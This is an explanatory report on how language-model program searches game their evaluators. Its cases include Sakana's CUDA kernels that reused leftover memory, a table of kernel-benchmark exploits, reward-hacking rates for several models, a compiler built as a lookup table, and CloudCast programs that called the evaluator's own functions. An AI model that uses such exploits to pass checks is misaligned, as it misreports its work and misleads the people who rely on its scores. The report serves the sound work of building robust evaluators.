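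### When no trusted final check is affordable

Sometimes the trusted brute-force check is too slow to run even once. Each extra node in a MAX-4-CUT gadget makes it about four times slower, so if 19 nodes take three hours, 30 nodes would take more than a thousand years. The result would then depend on the fast checker, which someone would first have to prove correct.

Some problems avoid this because a candidate can come with its own evidence. Nagda and colleagues also searched for networks that resemble random ones but have unusually large cuts, and they required AlphaEvolve to supply each network together with a division of it. One network has 124 nodes and a division into two groups that cuts 226 of its 248 links. Counting those links takes almost no time, and it doesn't matter whether another division cuts more. If a conjecture by Dmitriy Kunisky and Xifan Yu is true, this network raises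 a limit on what efficient algorithms can certify about random networks from 0.875 to 0.911. A gadget can't be checked this way because its proof requires that no division does better.

In the Janus experiments, the "real" evaluators were simulators. The battery evaluator simulates 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures, then predicts the cell's lifetime from its early wear. Janus protects its population from errors in the proxies but not from errors in this simulation. A laboratory could apply the rule by testing the best plan on physical cells.

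That is harder for the restocking policies, which Janus scored on 36 simulated periods of 180 days across eight shops. A real test of one policy would take half a year, and a shop could not test a second policy on exactly the same customers.

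## GPU kernels that passed the tests without doing the work

Testing a restocking policy in a shop takes months, but a GPU kernel runs in milliseconds, so an evaluator can measure every candidate's real speed instead of relying on a simulator. In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist, announced that another of its systems had written kernels up to 100 times faster than standard code. But some of those kernels skipped the calculation they were meant to speed up.

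### What a kernel does and how to score it

A GPU is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once, and a kernel is a program that runs on it, such as one that multiplies two matrices. Training and running a language model consist largely of such operations, so faster kernels save time and electricity. Most AI researchers use PyTorch, a software library with general-purpose kernels. A specialist can often write a faster kernel for a particular job in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* that few people have this skill, because the programmer must coordinate thousands of threads and decide which data to keep in the chip's small, fast memory. They add that a correct kernel can still be orders of magnitude slower than a good one.

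An evaluator therefore has to check both the answer and the speed. KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, supplies a reference PyTorch program for each task. The evaluator runs the reference and the candidate kernel on the same random inputs and checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance for rounding. It then compares their running times. If the reference takes 3 milliseconds and the kernel takes 2, the speedup is 1.5. The lab's announcement, *KernelBench*, described GPU programming as a task with "strong verification mechanisms".

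### Sakana AI's hundredfold speedups

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Sakana in which language models first translated each KernelBench reference into a working CUDA kernel. The system then used an evolutionary search like FunSearch's to look for faster versions, with up to five earlier correct kernels in each prompt. It also kept an archive of good kernels to use as examples for related tasks.

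Lange and colleagues reported that 186 of the 250 kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speedup of 1.52 among those 186 and 1.34 across all the tasks. For a few operations they reported speedups of 50 or more. In its announcement, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 401*, the company emphasized the largest speedups, "as high as 10—100x".

Sakana also published more than 17,000 kernels, which let other people test them. Users on X soon found that some did not work as described. One kernel had a claimed speedup of about 150 times, but a corrected version that did the whole calculation was about three times slower than PyTorch.

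Sakana acknowledged the problem within days. In a statement quoted in Halfacree (2025), *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. It apologized, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised a revised paper. According to Halfacree's original article, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run, so the team knew about this kind of exploit before the announcement but had not caught every case.

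### How a kernel can inherit the answer

A GPU program has to request a block of memory for its output. When a program no longer needs a block, PyTorch can keep it for reuse without erasing its contents. A later program that requests the same amount of memory may then get the same block, with the old numbers still in it.

Suppose the task is to multiply the lists (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) item by item. The evaluator runs the reference, which computes (4, 10, 18), saves a copy for the comparison, and releases the original memory block. The candidate kernel then requests a block of the same size, gets the same block, and writes nothing to it. The evaluator reads (4, 10, 18) from that block as the kernel's output and accepts the kernel. The measured time is also very short, because the kernel computes nothing. A kernel that computes only part of its output can pass in the same way.

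Running the kernel before the reference exposes the exploit. The block then contains zeros or numbers left over from another calculation, so the comparison fails. A kernel that does the work gives the same answer in either order. A user on X ran one of Sakana's kernels both ways, and it passed only when the reference ran first. An evaluator can also prevent the exploit by filling the block with meaningless values before running the kernel.

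As with GenProg's empty list, this needs no intent to cheat, since an ordinary bug can also leave a kernel's output unwritten.

### What remained after the correction

Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarizes a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha says preliminary results put the true gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or speedups of 1.1x to 2x.

The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), followed in September. It gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels under more varied conditions. The original study covered only the forward pass, but robust-kbench can also test the backward pass, which computes how to adjust a model during training. According to Turing, a company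 that builds AI benchmarks, the measured speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x, which is within Ha's range, once the team had dealt with contaminated tasks.

The median speedup was only 1.34 even in the first paper. A few absurdly large speedups barely change the median, but they determine the maximum, and the announcement was based on the largest values.

### Tasks that need no work

Some KernelBench tasks were flawed. One type of task applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and then took the average. For a list of 1,000 numbers, the average is always 1/1,000, so a kernel can return that constant without reading its input and be correct every time. Such a kernel computes exactly what the task specifies, so this isn't strictly a false acceptance, but the speedup is useless for real calculations.

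METR, a testing organization, removed more than 40 flawed tasks when it used KernelBench. *KernelBench v0.1*, Scaling Intelligence Lab's 2025 revision of the benchmark, repaired most of the flawed tasks and replaced a few. Because similar operations occur in real models, it kept some of the tasks METR had removed.

The lab also made many tasks larger. Starting a kernel takes a little time, and dozens of the original tasks were so small that this overhead could dominate the measurement. For example, if starting takes 0.010 milliseconds, making the calculation three times as fast, from 0.003 to 0.001 milliseconds, reduces the total only from 0.013 to 0.011, a measured speedup of 1.18 times. Most tasks now take between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

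Finally, the new version can draw test inputs from several distributions. The original inputs followed a bell curve centered on zero, so the average of a million of them is usually within a few thousandths of zero. A kernel that was supposed to compute this average but always returned zero would pass if the tolerance were 0.01. It would fail on inputs that are all positive and average about 1. But the bell curve is still the default, so users have to choose the more demanding inputs.

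### Catching the exploits

Better tasks don't stop a kernel from interfering with the evaluator. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents optimize the 235 problems in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark Nvidia released in March 2026. They flagged 14.5% of the submissions and described the exploits they saw. The table combines their list with the one in *KernelBench v0.1*.

| Exploit | Check that catches it |
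|---|---|
| Return an answer saved from an earlier run | Fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses for each timed run |
| Do the calculation once, then skip it | Several correctness trials with different random inputs |
| Return a placeholder that computes its values only when compared | A strict check of the output's type |
| Do the work where the timer doesn't measure it | Limits on parallel work, and a wait for all work to finish before the clock stops |
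| Replace the timing function | A check that the function is still at the same memory address |
| Calculate with less precise numbers | Tighter tolerances |
| Write a new kernel but never call it | Analysis of which parts of the code can run |
| Hide ready-made machine code in the program | Inspection of the source code, partly by a language model |

One exploit used a feature that records a series of GPU operations and replays them. The first pass did the calculation and filled the output with correct results. The recording was empty, so the replays did nothing, and the evaluator timed only the replays.

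Other precautions deal with inaccurate timing rather than cheating. SOL-ExecBench fixes the GPU's clock speed, runs each kernel ten times before timing it, and clears the GPU's cache before each timed run. Otherwise a kernel could look faster because the GPU was running faster or already had the data in its cache. Most problems also come in about 16 sizes, so a kernel tuned to one size gains little.

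Whether a shortcut counts as cheating can depend on the benchmark's rules. The Scaling Intelligence Lab objects to programs that call Nvidia's matrix library, because its benchmark is meant to test whether models can write kernels. SOL-ExecBench accepts solutions that use the same library. Such a program can be correct and fast, so comparing outputs and times cannot determine whether it cheated.

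SOL-ExecBench bans parallel streams of work because agents used them to hide calculations from the timer, but the ban also stops some legitimate kernels from using them to run faster. New exploits keep appearing, so people review each kernel before it becomes a new baseline for the benchmark. The Scaling Intelligence Lab also recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand.

Some evidence suggests that these defenses work outside the laboratory. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (2026) describes a system that combines fixed rules, physical limits and a language model that looks for cheating. When the model finds a new exploit with high confidence, the system turns it into a rule that takes little compute to run. In three live programming competitions, hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998 after the organizers introduced the system.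 These figures include only detected exploits.

### Faster than the hardware allows

A physical limit can reveal that something is wrong even when nobody knows which exploit a kernel used. A chip can perform only so many operations per second and move only so much data per second. Dividing the required work by these maximum rates gives two minimum times, and no kernel that does all the work can beat the longer one:

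minimum time = the larger of (operations / peak operations per second) and (bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

*KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100. The ordinary method needs 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. The chip can perform at most about 990 trillion per second in the number format used, so the calculation takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. The longer of these times, 0.138 milliseconds, is the limit. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds, the largest possible speedup would be about 1.45, so a claimed speedup of 150 would be absurd.

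SOL-ExecBench also bases its score on this limit ("SOL" stands for "speed of light"). If L is the limit, B is the time of an already optimized baseline and K is the new kernel's time, then:

score = (B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L))

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that also takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1. A kernel that takes 40 would score 1.25, which should be impossible, so the benchmark flags it for inspection. This score is more informative than speedup alone. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and how close it came to the limit, because some of the PyTorch programs are very slow.

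A kernel can beat the limit legitimately. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, only scales each row of the other matrix. For matrices of the size above, that takes about 17 million multiplications instead of 137 billion operations. If the reference treats the diagonal matrix like any other, a kernel that uses this shortcut can be correct and far faster. Sakana's claimed speedup of about 57 times on such a task is therefore possible. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool uses only the shapes of the inputs, not their values, so it can miss such shortcuts and set the limit too high.

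The limit also doesn't catch fake gains that are physically possible. In the SOL-ExecBench example, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds but appears to take 75 would pass, so the other checks are still necessary.

Results under stricter conditions are mixed. Turing reports that the best model's average speedup on KernelBench fell from 1.43 to 0.88, slower than the reference, after Meta's version added hidden input distributions and allowed the reference to use a faster number format. But *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that kernels written entirely by coding agents won awards in three categories of a contest with 245 submissions, including first place for a fully automated entry.

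### Public scores and private results

A kernel can pass all of these checks and still be of little use, because people run kernels as parts of larger programs. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), by four researchers at Weco AI, measures how often gains on a test carry over to more realistic work. The same team reprinted the paper in full as an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later study of other programming tasks, so some papers cite *SpecBench* for the method.

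The study gave agents a public score to improve over 100 steps and then judged their work by a private score they never saw. For 43 kernel tasks, the public score was the kernel's speedup on its own, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The study also included ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of scheduling, packing and similar problems from programming contests. For these tasks, the public score came from a limited set of test cases and the private score from the full set.

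The hacking rate is the percentage of tasks on which the public score improves but the private score does not. A kernel counts toward this rate if its public speedup is above 1 and its private speedup is 1 or less, or if the private test fails. The hacking gap is the public improvement minus the private improvement, each relative to the starting program. For example, a kernel that is 50% faster on its own but makes training 10% slower has a gap of 0.5 − (−0.1) = 0.6.

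The team tested three models from late 2025:

| Model | Kernel hacking rate | Kernel hacking gap | ALE-Bench hacking rate | ALE-Bench hacking gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 | 43.3% | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 | 55.7% | 1.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 | 33.3% | 0.83 |

The overall rates, including further runs in which the agents reviewed their own work, were 73.8% for kernels and 46.8% for ALE-Bench. The ALE-Bench figures for individual models are uncertain because there were only ten tasks and results varied widely between runs.

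Longer searches made the problem worse. On the kernel tasks, the gap between the percentage with a public gain and the percentage with a private gain grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 points after 100. Most of the real improvements seem to come early, and later steps seem increasingly to produce changes that help only the public score.

"Hacking" is a misleading name for some of these cases. Suppose an operation takes 2% of a model's training time and an honest kernel makes it 1.5 times as fast. Training time then falls by less than 1%. Ordinary variation in timing could hide that gain, so the kernel might count as a hack. On ALE-Bench, an agent can overfit a small set of test cases just by keeping whatever scores best. The rates are therefore good evidence that public scores exaggerate progress, but they don't measure how often agents exploit a flaw in the evaluator.

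*SpecBench*, a later study, supports this distinction. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to build 30 larger programs and compared their results on visible tests with those on hidden tests that combined the same features. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others. In one extreme case of an exploit, an agent was supposed to write a compiler, which turns source code into instructions for a computer. It instead stored the expected output for each visible test in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

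The Weco AI team also tried showing an agent the history of its search and asking whether it was exploiting the benchmark. With a 15% chance of such a review after each step, the hacking rate on kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but chances of 10% and 20% did not help. There is no obvious reason why only the middle value would work, so some of the drop may be luck. Reviewing every new best result lowered the hacking rate on kernels to 59.1% but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%.

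### Less hacking in self-improved agents

Weco AI reported a more encouraging result in September 2026 in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). One AI agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another, which controls how a language model searches for solutions. The system kept a new version only if its solutions scored better on private data. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. None of the tasks used to choose those seven involved GPU kernels.

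The team then tested four agents on kernels. The hacking rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for a version from about halfway through and 32% for the final one. An agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%.

These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier 73.8%, because the new study ran for only 20 steps, used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and defined a hack differently. It counts a kernel as a hack if the kernel's speedup on its own is above 1.02 and it keeps less than half of that speedup in training, or if it crashes in training. A kernel that is three times as fast on its own and 1.2 times as fast in training is a hack under this definition but not under the earlier one.

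The test also covered only 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train, with three runs of each, so the final agent's advantage over the human-built one amounts to about three combinations. The fall from 55% to 32% is larger, at about nine combinations, but comes from a single line of agents.

Srikanth and colleagues do not know which rewrites caused the fall. Every coding prompt in the final agent includes a reminder that a hidden test will determine the language model's score, which may encourage more general solutions. The agent also has a rule meant to avoid choosing a candidate because of one lucky high score. That rule probably doesn't explain the fall, because it never changed the agent's choice of candidate when the team replayed it on the agent's test runs.

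## Scientific and systems software scored on sample data

A search that keeps the highest-scoring program can select one that scored well by chance. This can't happen with matrix multiplication schemes, which either satisfy every equation or don't, but a lot of useful software has no exact check. Researchers judge a forecasting program by its error on past data, and a scheduling program by its costs in a simulator. In 2025, Google and the University of California, Berkeley, each reported that language models had written programs of this sort that beat the best published ones. The reliability of such a result depends largely on which data were used to score the program.

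### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose a search produces 1,000 programs that are all equally good. Each has a true score of 0.800, meaning the average it would get on unlimited data, but each measured score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. Most of the measured scores lie between 0.790 and 0.810. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve, however, is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best program appears to score

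0.800 + 3.24 × 0.005 ≈ 0.816

The top-scoring program's lead was only luck, so its score falls back to 0.800 on fresh data. Longer searches inflate the top score more. The best of 10 such programs would appear to score about 0.808, and the best of a million about 0.824.

Noise can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 1,000 programs had a true score of 0.810, it would rank first only about 12% of the time.

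The standard remedy for inflated scores is a held-out test, for which researchers divide their data into training, validation and test sets. The search scores candidates on the training data. The team then uses the validation data to choose among the finalists and runs the winner once on the test data. The test score isn't inflated, because it played no part in choosing the program. If the team changes the program after a disappointing test score and tests it again on the same data, that data now serves as validation data. A held-out test also covers only data similar to the training data, so FunSearch's bin-packing programs could pass one and still do badly on items of other sizes.

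Averaging repeated runs helps when a program's score varies between runs. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that train simulated robots and other agents. On a task in which a robot arm moves an object, one program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random seed. The average of 16 runs has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single run. In the example above, the best of 1,000 equal programs would then appear to score 0.804, and a program with a true score of 0.810 would almost always rank first.

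Running every candidate sixteen times would usually take too much computing time, so Li and colleagues test candidates in stages. Every candidate gets a short run with one seed, promising ones get a longer run with two seeds, and the top five get a full run with three. For 230 candidates, they estimate that this takes about 87 GPU hours instead of 1,330. The published scores seem to come from the same full runs that picked the winner, so they may still be slightly too high.

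If a program gives the same output every time on the same data, rerunning it can't show whether its score was lucky. Any luck comes from which data the researchers happened to have, and only testing on more data or fresh data can reveal it.

### Google's tree search

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that writes scientific programs to maximize a score. The user supplies a description of the problem, the data and the scoring rule. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main experiments, writes a Python program, and a sandbox runs and scores it. The model then rewrites one of the earlier programs, and each new version branches from the one it rewrote, forming a tree.

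At each step, ERA rewrites the program with the highest value of

rank score + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + v)

Programs with better results get a higher rank score. ERA uses ranks because raw scores have different scales on different tasks. The rest of the formula is a bonus for programs that the search has explored less. Here n is the number of programs in the tree, and v is a program's visit count, which starts at 1 and goes up by 1 whenever the program gains a descendant. N is the sum of all visit counts, and c, which sets the size of the bonus, is 1.

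Suppose the tree has 100 programs and 400 visits. A program with no descendants has v = 1, so its bonus is 0.01 × 20 / 2 = 0.10. A program with 18 descendants has v = 19 and a bonus of 0.01. If rank scores run from 0 to 1, that difference equals about nine places in the ranking. ERA therefore works mostly on the best programs but sometimes tries newer ones, and it can return to any earlier program when a series of changes stops improving the score. Scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

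The user can also add a research idea to the prompt, such as a summary of a published method. For some experiments, the team had a model compare two methods and then told ERA to combine the best parts of both.

A 2026 revision of the paper compares a tree of 128 programs with the best of 1,000 independent attempts, using five language models on two tasks. The tree did better in nine of the ten comparisons, but these are validation scores, and each is the best of three experiments. On the single-cell data task, two of the five gaps were smaller than the typical variation between experiments. The advantage is clearer for flu forecasting, where most gaps were several times larger than that variation.

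### Which of Google's results used unseen data

ERA's published results differ in how well the team separated the search from the final test.

| Task | Data that guided the search | Data behind the published score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining single-cell data | 40,000 cells from one dataset | Six other datasets | 14% better than the best published method |
| COVID-19 forecasts, whole season | The preceding six weeks | The weeks that followed | Error score of 26, against 29 for the official ensemble |
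| Time series | Official validation data | Official test data | Beat every entry on a May 2025 leaderboard |
| Zebrafish brain activity | Validation part of the recording | Test part of the recording | Lower error than earlier methods |
| Difficult integrals | 19 integrals | 19 other integrals | Solved 17 |
| Satellite images | No separate validation set described | 420 test images | Overlap score above 0.80 |

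The single-cell result is the most convincing. Laboratories measure which genes are active in individual cells, but differences in equipment and procedure can look like differences between the cells. The programs are meant to remove the technical differences and keep the biological ones. ERA's best program combined two published methods, ComBat and BBKNN. ComBat corrects for differences that affect a whole batch of cells, and BBKNN then links similar cells across batches. Adding ComBat to the published version of BBKNN also improved it, which helps to explain the gain. Of the 87 programs the team tested, 40 beat every published method on the leaderboard.

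The search scored programs on samples of 20,000 cells, so it didn't detect that some would run out of memory or time on the six test datasets, which contain about 1.7 million cells in total. One repeat of the BBKNN search produced a program that completed only 30 of the 78 test measurements. Experts read 33 of the programs and found that two were mislabeled because they didn't follow the requested method. One was supposed to implement Scanorama but called a library function for a different method.

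The evidence on COVID-19 forecasting is weaker. Each week of the 2024–2025 season, teams sent the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention forecasts of hospital admissions, and the agency combined them into an ensemble. Aygün and colleagues had ERA make the same forecasts afterwards, using the figures available on 1 May 2025, which could include corrections that the original teams didn't have. ERA's average error score over the season was 26, against 29 for the ensemble, but in the last three weeks the ensemble did better, with 12.85 against ERA's 14.39.

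A second experiment was tested on those same three weeks, and 14 of ERA's strategies beat the ensemble. The best, a hybrid of two teams' methods, scored 11.63. The experiment included dozens of strategies, so the winner probably had some luck, but it had also come second in the earlier validation weeks. Three weeks in one season can't show whether it would keep its lead in another.

The team collected 38 integrals that a standard numerical routine gets wrong and randomly chose half for the search. The evolved program splits the infinite range into pieces, integrates each one, and uses a classical technique to estimate the limit of their sum. It got 17 of the other 19 integrals within 3% of the right answer. With only 19 test problems, the true success rate on similar integrals could plausibly be from about 67% to 99%.

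The satellite program labels each pixel of an image as, for example, building or road. Its result is the hardest to interpret because Aygün and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no validation set. If the search chose programs by their scores on the test images, the published score isn't a held-out result.

Even a good held-out score does little to explain why a program works. Aygün and colleagues cite a later study in which researchers used the same search method to model a simulated zebrafish brain. At first, the models predicted activity well by using statistical shortcuts. They recovered the mechanism only after the researchers supplied a wiring diagram of the neurons.

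### Why public leaderboards wear out

A public leaderboard scores every entry on the same test data. Each team can submit a program, see its score, and keep only the changes that raise it. Over hundreds of submissions, this has the same effect as picking the best of 1,000 noisy scores, even if every team is honest. The top entries come to fit the quirks of that test set, and small differences between their scores become weak evidence of which program is better.

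Test data can also leak into the data companies use to train their models, as happened with GIFT-Eval, the time-series benchmark in the table. In August 2025 its organizers changed their definition of an important category because of widespread leakage, a month after correcting some of the data and scoring. Aygün and colleagues compared ERA with a copy of the leaderboard from 18 May 2025 and chose not to submit to the live one. The comparison is therefore consistent, but it does not show how ERA would rank against later entries.

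The team had also chosen ERA's design by submitting its programs to 16 past competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website, and keeping the design that ranked highest. ERA's high rank there is therefore not an independent test. The scientific tasks are better evidence, because the team chose the design before trying it on them.

Forecasting can avoid the problem. If a team has to submit its forecast before the week it covers begins, the test data doesn't exist yet, so nobody can fit a program to it or leak it.

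### Berkeley's systems studies

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, argue that research on computer systems is especially well suited to this kind of search because researchers can test whether a scheduling rule is cheaper or faster by running it. The Berkeley team applied OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to most of its 11 tasks. Each search took 12 hours or less and cost at most about $20.

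One task concerns spot instances, which are spare computers that cloud companies rent out for 60% to 90% less than the normal price but can take back at any time. The goal is to finish a job before its deadline as cheaply as possible, and each switch to a new computer takes some setup time. The best published rule, Uniform Progress, compares the work done so far with a steady schedule. If the job is behind, the rule takes any spot instance on offer, even one that will soon disappear, so it can waste a lot of time on setup. The evolved program tracks how stable spot instances have been lately and waits if they keep disappearing and there is time to spare.

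On average, the evolved program saved 7% more than Uniform Progress, and it met every deadline in the simulations. It switches to a full-price computer once the remaining time is only just enough to finish the job, which is a reason to expect it to meet deadlines on other data too. The 7% gain is less certain to hold on other data, because the published average includes the 30% of recorded spot-availability histories that were used in the search. If the gain were 10% on those histories and 5.7% on the rest, the average would still be 7%. A separate figure for the unseen 70% would have avoided this problem. In another experiment, the team searched with only one pattern of availability, and the resulting program did worse on other patterns.

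A second task involves language models that are divided into many "experts", only some of which process each piece of text. The experts are spread over several GPUs, and an algorithm has to rearrange them when some become busier than others. An open-source program from the company DeepSeek took 540 milliseconds to do this, and a private program from a leading AI laboratory took 19.6 milliseconds. The evolved program balanced the load equally well in 3.7 milliseconds, about five times as fast as the private program, although a summary table in the same paper lists the speedup as twofold.

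Most of the gain came from replacing a slow loop with a zigzag pattern. For example, if eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the pattern assigns the first four to GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next four to GPUs 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each GPU then has a total load of 9.

The zigzag is fast because it considers only the order of the loads, not their sizes, but this can make it balance them less evenly. For example, if six experts have loads of 9, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1, and two GPUs have room for three experts each, the zigzag produces totals of 13 and 7. DeepSeek's slower method gives each expert to the least busy GPU with room for it, for totals of 11 and 9. The evolved program adds other steps to the zigzag, so it may handle this case better. But the team tested it in a 168-line simulator with loads based on two collections of text, and describes no separate test on other loads.

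The private program already used a zigzag, so the idea wasn't new. But the language models had probably never seen that program, which suggests that the search found the pattern independently. On another task, choosing the order in which a database should process transactions, the search arrived at the best published rule. Cheng and colleagues think the model had probably seen the paper describing that rule in its training data.

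To make evaluators more reliable, they recommend testing candidates on varied workloads, including unusual ones. They also suggest combining several measures, such as correctness, speed and robustness, and adding tests designed to expose cheating. In one of their experiments, programs skipped a stage of the evaluation and still got high scores. To save resources, they would run only the best candidates on detailed simulators and the real system.

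### Programs that used the evaluator as an oracle

In CloudCast, one of the 11 Berkeley tasks, the goal is to find a cheap way to transfer data between several clouds. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel used it to compare search strategies in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (October 2026). They reported that some programs written for the task had cheated, which they noticed when they read the programs by hand.

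The evaluator calls the candidate program, and a Python program can look up which functions called it. One candidate, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, searched those functions for names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner". It then tried to use the matching functions to score several transfer plans so it could return the one with the highest score.

A program that calls the evaluator's functions may still return a valid plan, so checking the plan alone wouldn't reveal the calls. But the program isn't a good algorithm for planning transfers, because those functions aren't available outside the test.

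Sakarvadia and colleagues found that honest programs reached scores of at most about 0.01, while the cheating ones typically exceeded 0.015. They therefore discarded every result above 0.015. The score is 1 / (1 + cost), with the cost in dollars, so the two figures are easy to convert:

- A score of 0.01 means a cost of $99.
- A score of 0.015 means a cost of about $65.67.

The cut-off would therefore reject any legitimate program that reduced the cost by more than about a third. Such a reduction may be unlikely, but the search is meant to find large improvements. The cut-off can also miss cheating, since a program that used the evaluator to reduce the cost to $70 would score 0.0141 and stay in the results. The average scores of the simpler search strategies in the study differ by only about 0.0001, so one such program among 12 runs could change which strategy looks best.

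The cut-off is reasonable for comparing search strategies, but a search for new algorithms needs a better check. One option is to treat a high score as a reason to read the program, as SOL-ExecBench does with kernels that seem to beat the hardware's limits. Another is to run the program in a separate process that contains none of the evaluator's code. The program would write its plan to a file, which the evaluator would then read and score.

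A cut-off is safer when it comes from a proof instead of past results. One common test problem is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles don't overlap, so their total area is at most 1, and the sum of their squared radii is at most 1/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the radii is then at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. A program that reports more than 3 must be wrong, so discarding it can't lose a real advance.

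### Review by a second model

Another way to catch cheating is to have a second language model review each program after the evaluator has scored it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a search system with such a reviewer, tested on the 26-circle problem. If the reviewer flags a program for exploiting the scoring code, the search doesn't build on that program.

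The team tested two OpenAI models as programmers, GPT-5.2-codex and the cheaper GPT-5.1-codex-mini, and used the cheaper one as the reviewer throughout. In some runs, the programmer could look up earlier attempts in a database. The table gives the best score from two runs in each setting. For the runs without review, it leaves out any score above 3.

| Programmer | Database of earlier attempts | Programs flagged | Best score with review | Best score without review |
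|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Cheating clearly occurred, since GPT-5.2-codex produced programs with scores above 10 billion when there was no review. But ignoring every score above 3 at the end worked at least as well as the review in all four settings. These figures don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that the review improved the results for the stronger model. The review also used part of a fixed budget, so the search produced fewer programs. With only two runs per setting, the small differences in score could be due to chance.

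The paper doesn't report how often the reviewer raised false alarms or missed cheating, so some of the flagged programs may have been legitimate. The reviewer flagged none of the cheaper model's programs, which could mean that the model never cheated or that the reviewer missed it, although none of the model's scores without review were impossible. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models cheat more, but they compared only two models on one problem.

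In circle packing, a computer can also confirm the final answer without a reviewer by checking that none of the 325 pairs of circles overlap and that every circle lies inside the square. A reviewer would be more useful for a task like CloudCast, where the output can be valid even if the program cheated.

How much a reviewer helps depends on how often it accepts spurious improvements and how often it rejects real ones. In the earlier example, an evaluator passes one real improvement and ten spurious ones for every 10,000 candidates. If a reviewer catches 90% of the spurious ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the real ones, an expected 0.95 real and 1 spurious remain. The share of accepted candidates that are real rises from 9% to about 49%, so about half are still spurious. The benefit would be smaller if the reviewer tended to miss the same mistakes as the evaluator.

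### Giving reasons as well as a score

A single score doesn't show a language model why a program did badly. *From Intents to Algorithms* (Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz, 2026) proposes an evaluator that also returns a structured description of each important failure. The paper applies this to a transport network, which carries data traffic between cities and districts. When the network can't carry all the traffic, an algorithm has to decide which requests to accept and how to route them.

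Ojaghi and colleagues call the description a "failure witness". It identifies the test case, the type of failure, the requests and links involved, what the program did, and what a better solution would have done. For example, it might record that the program rejected an urgent request because less important traffic had already filled a particular link. The language model could then change the order in which the program handles requests. A score alone, such as 0.94, would not show what to change.

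The design also limits what a bad program can do, because the model writes only the rules for ranking requests and routes. Separate, trusted code checks that each route is fast enough and has enough capacity before accepting a request, much as FunSearch's skeleton prevents invalid cap sets. Ojaghi and colleagues prove that no ranking rule can make this code break the limits on capacity or delay, though a poor rule can still waste capacity.

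Detailed feedback makes held-out data even more important, because a description reveals more about a case than a score does, and the model could add a special rule for that one case. Ojaghi and colleagues therefore take descriptions only from training cases. They choose the final program using validation cases, then run it on the test cases only once.

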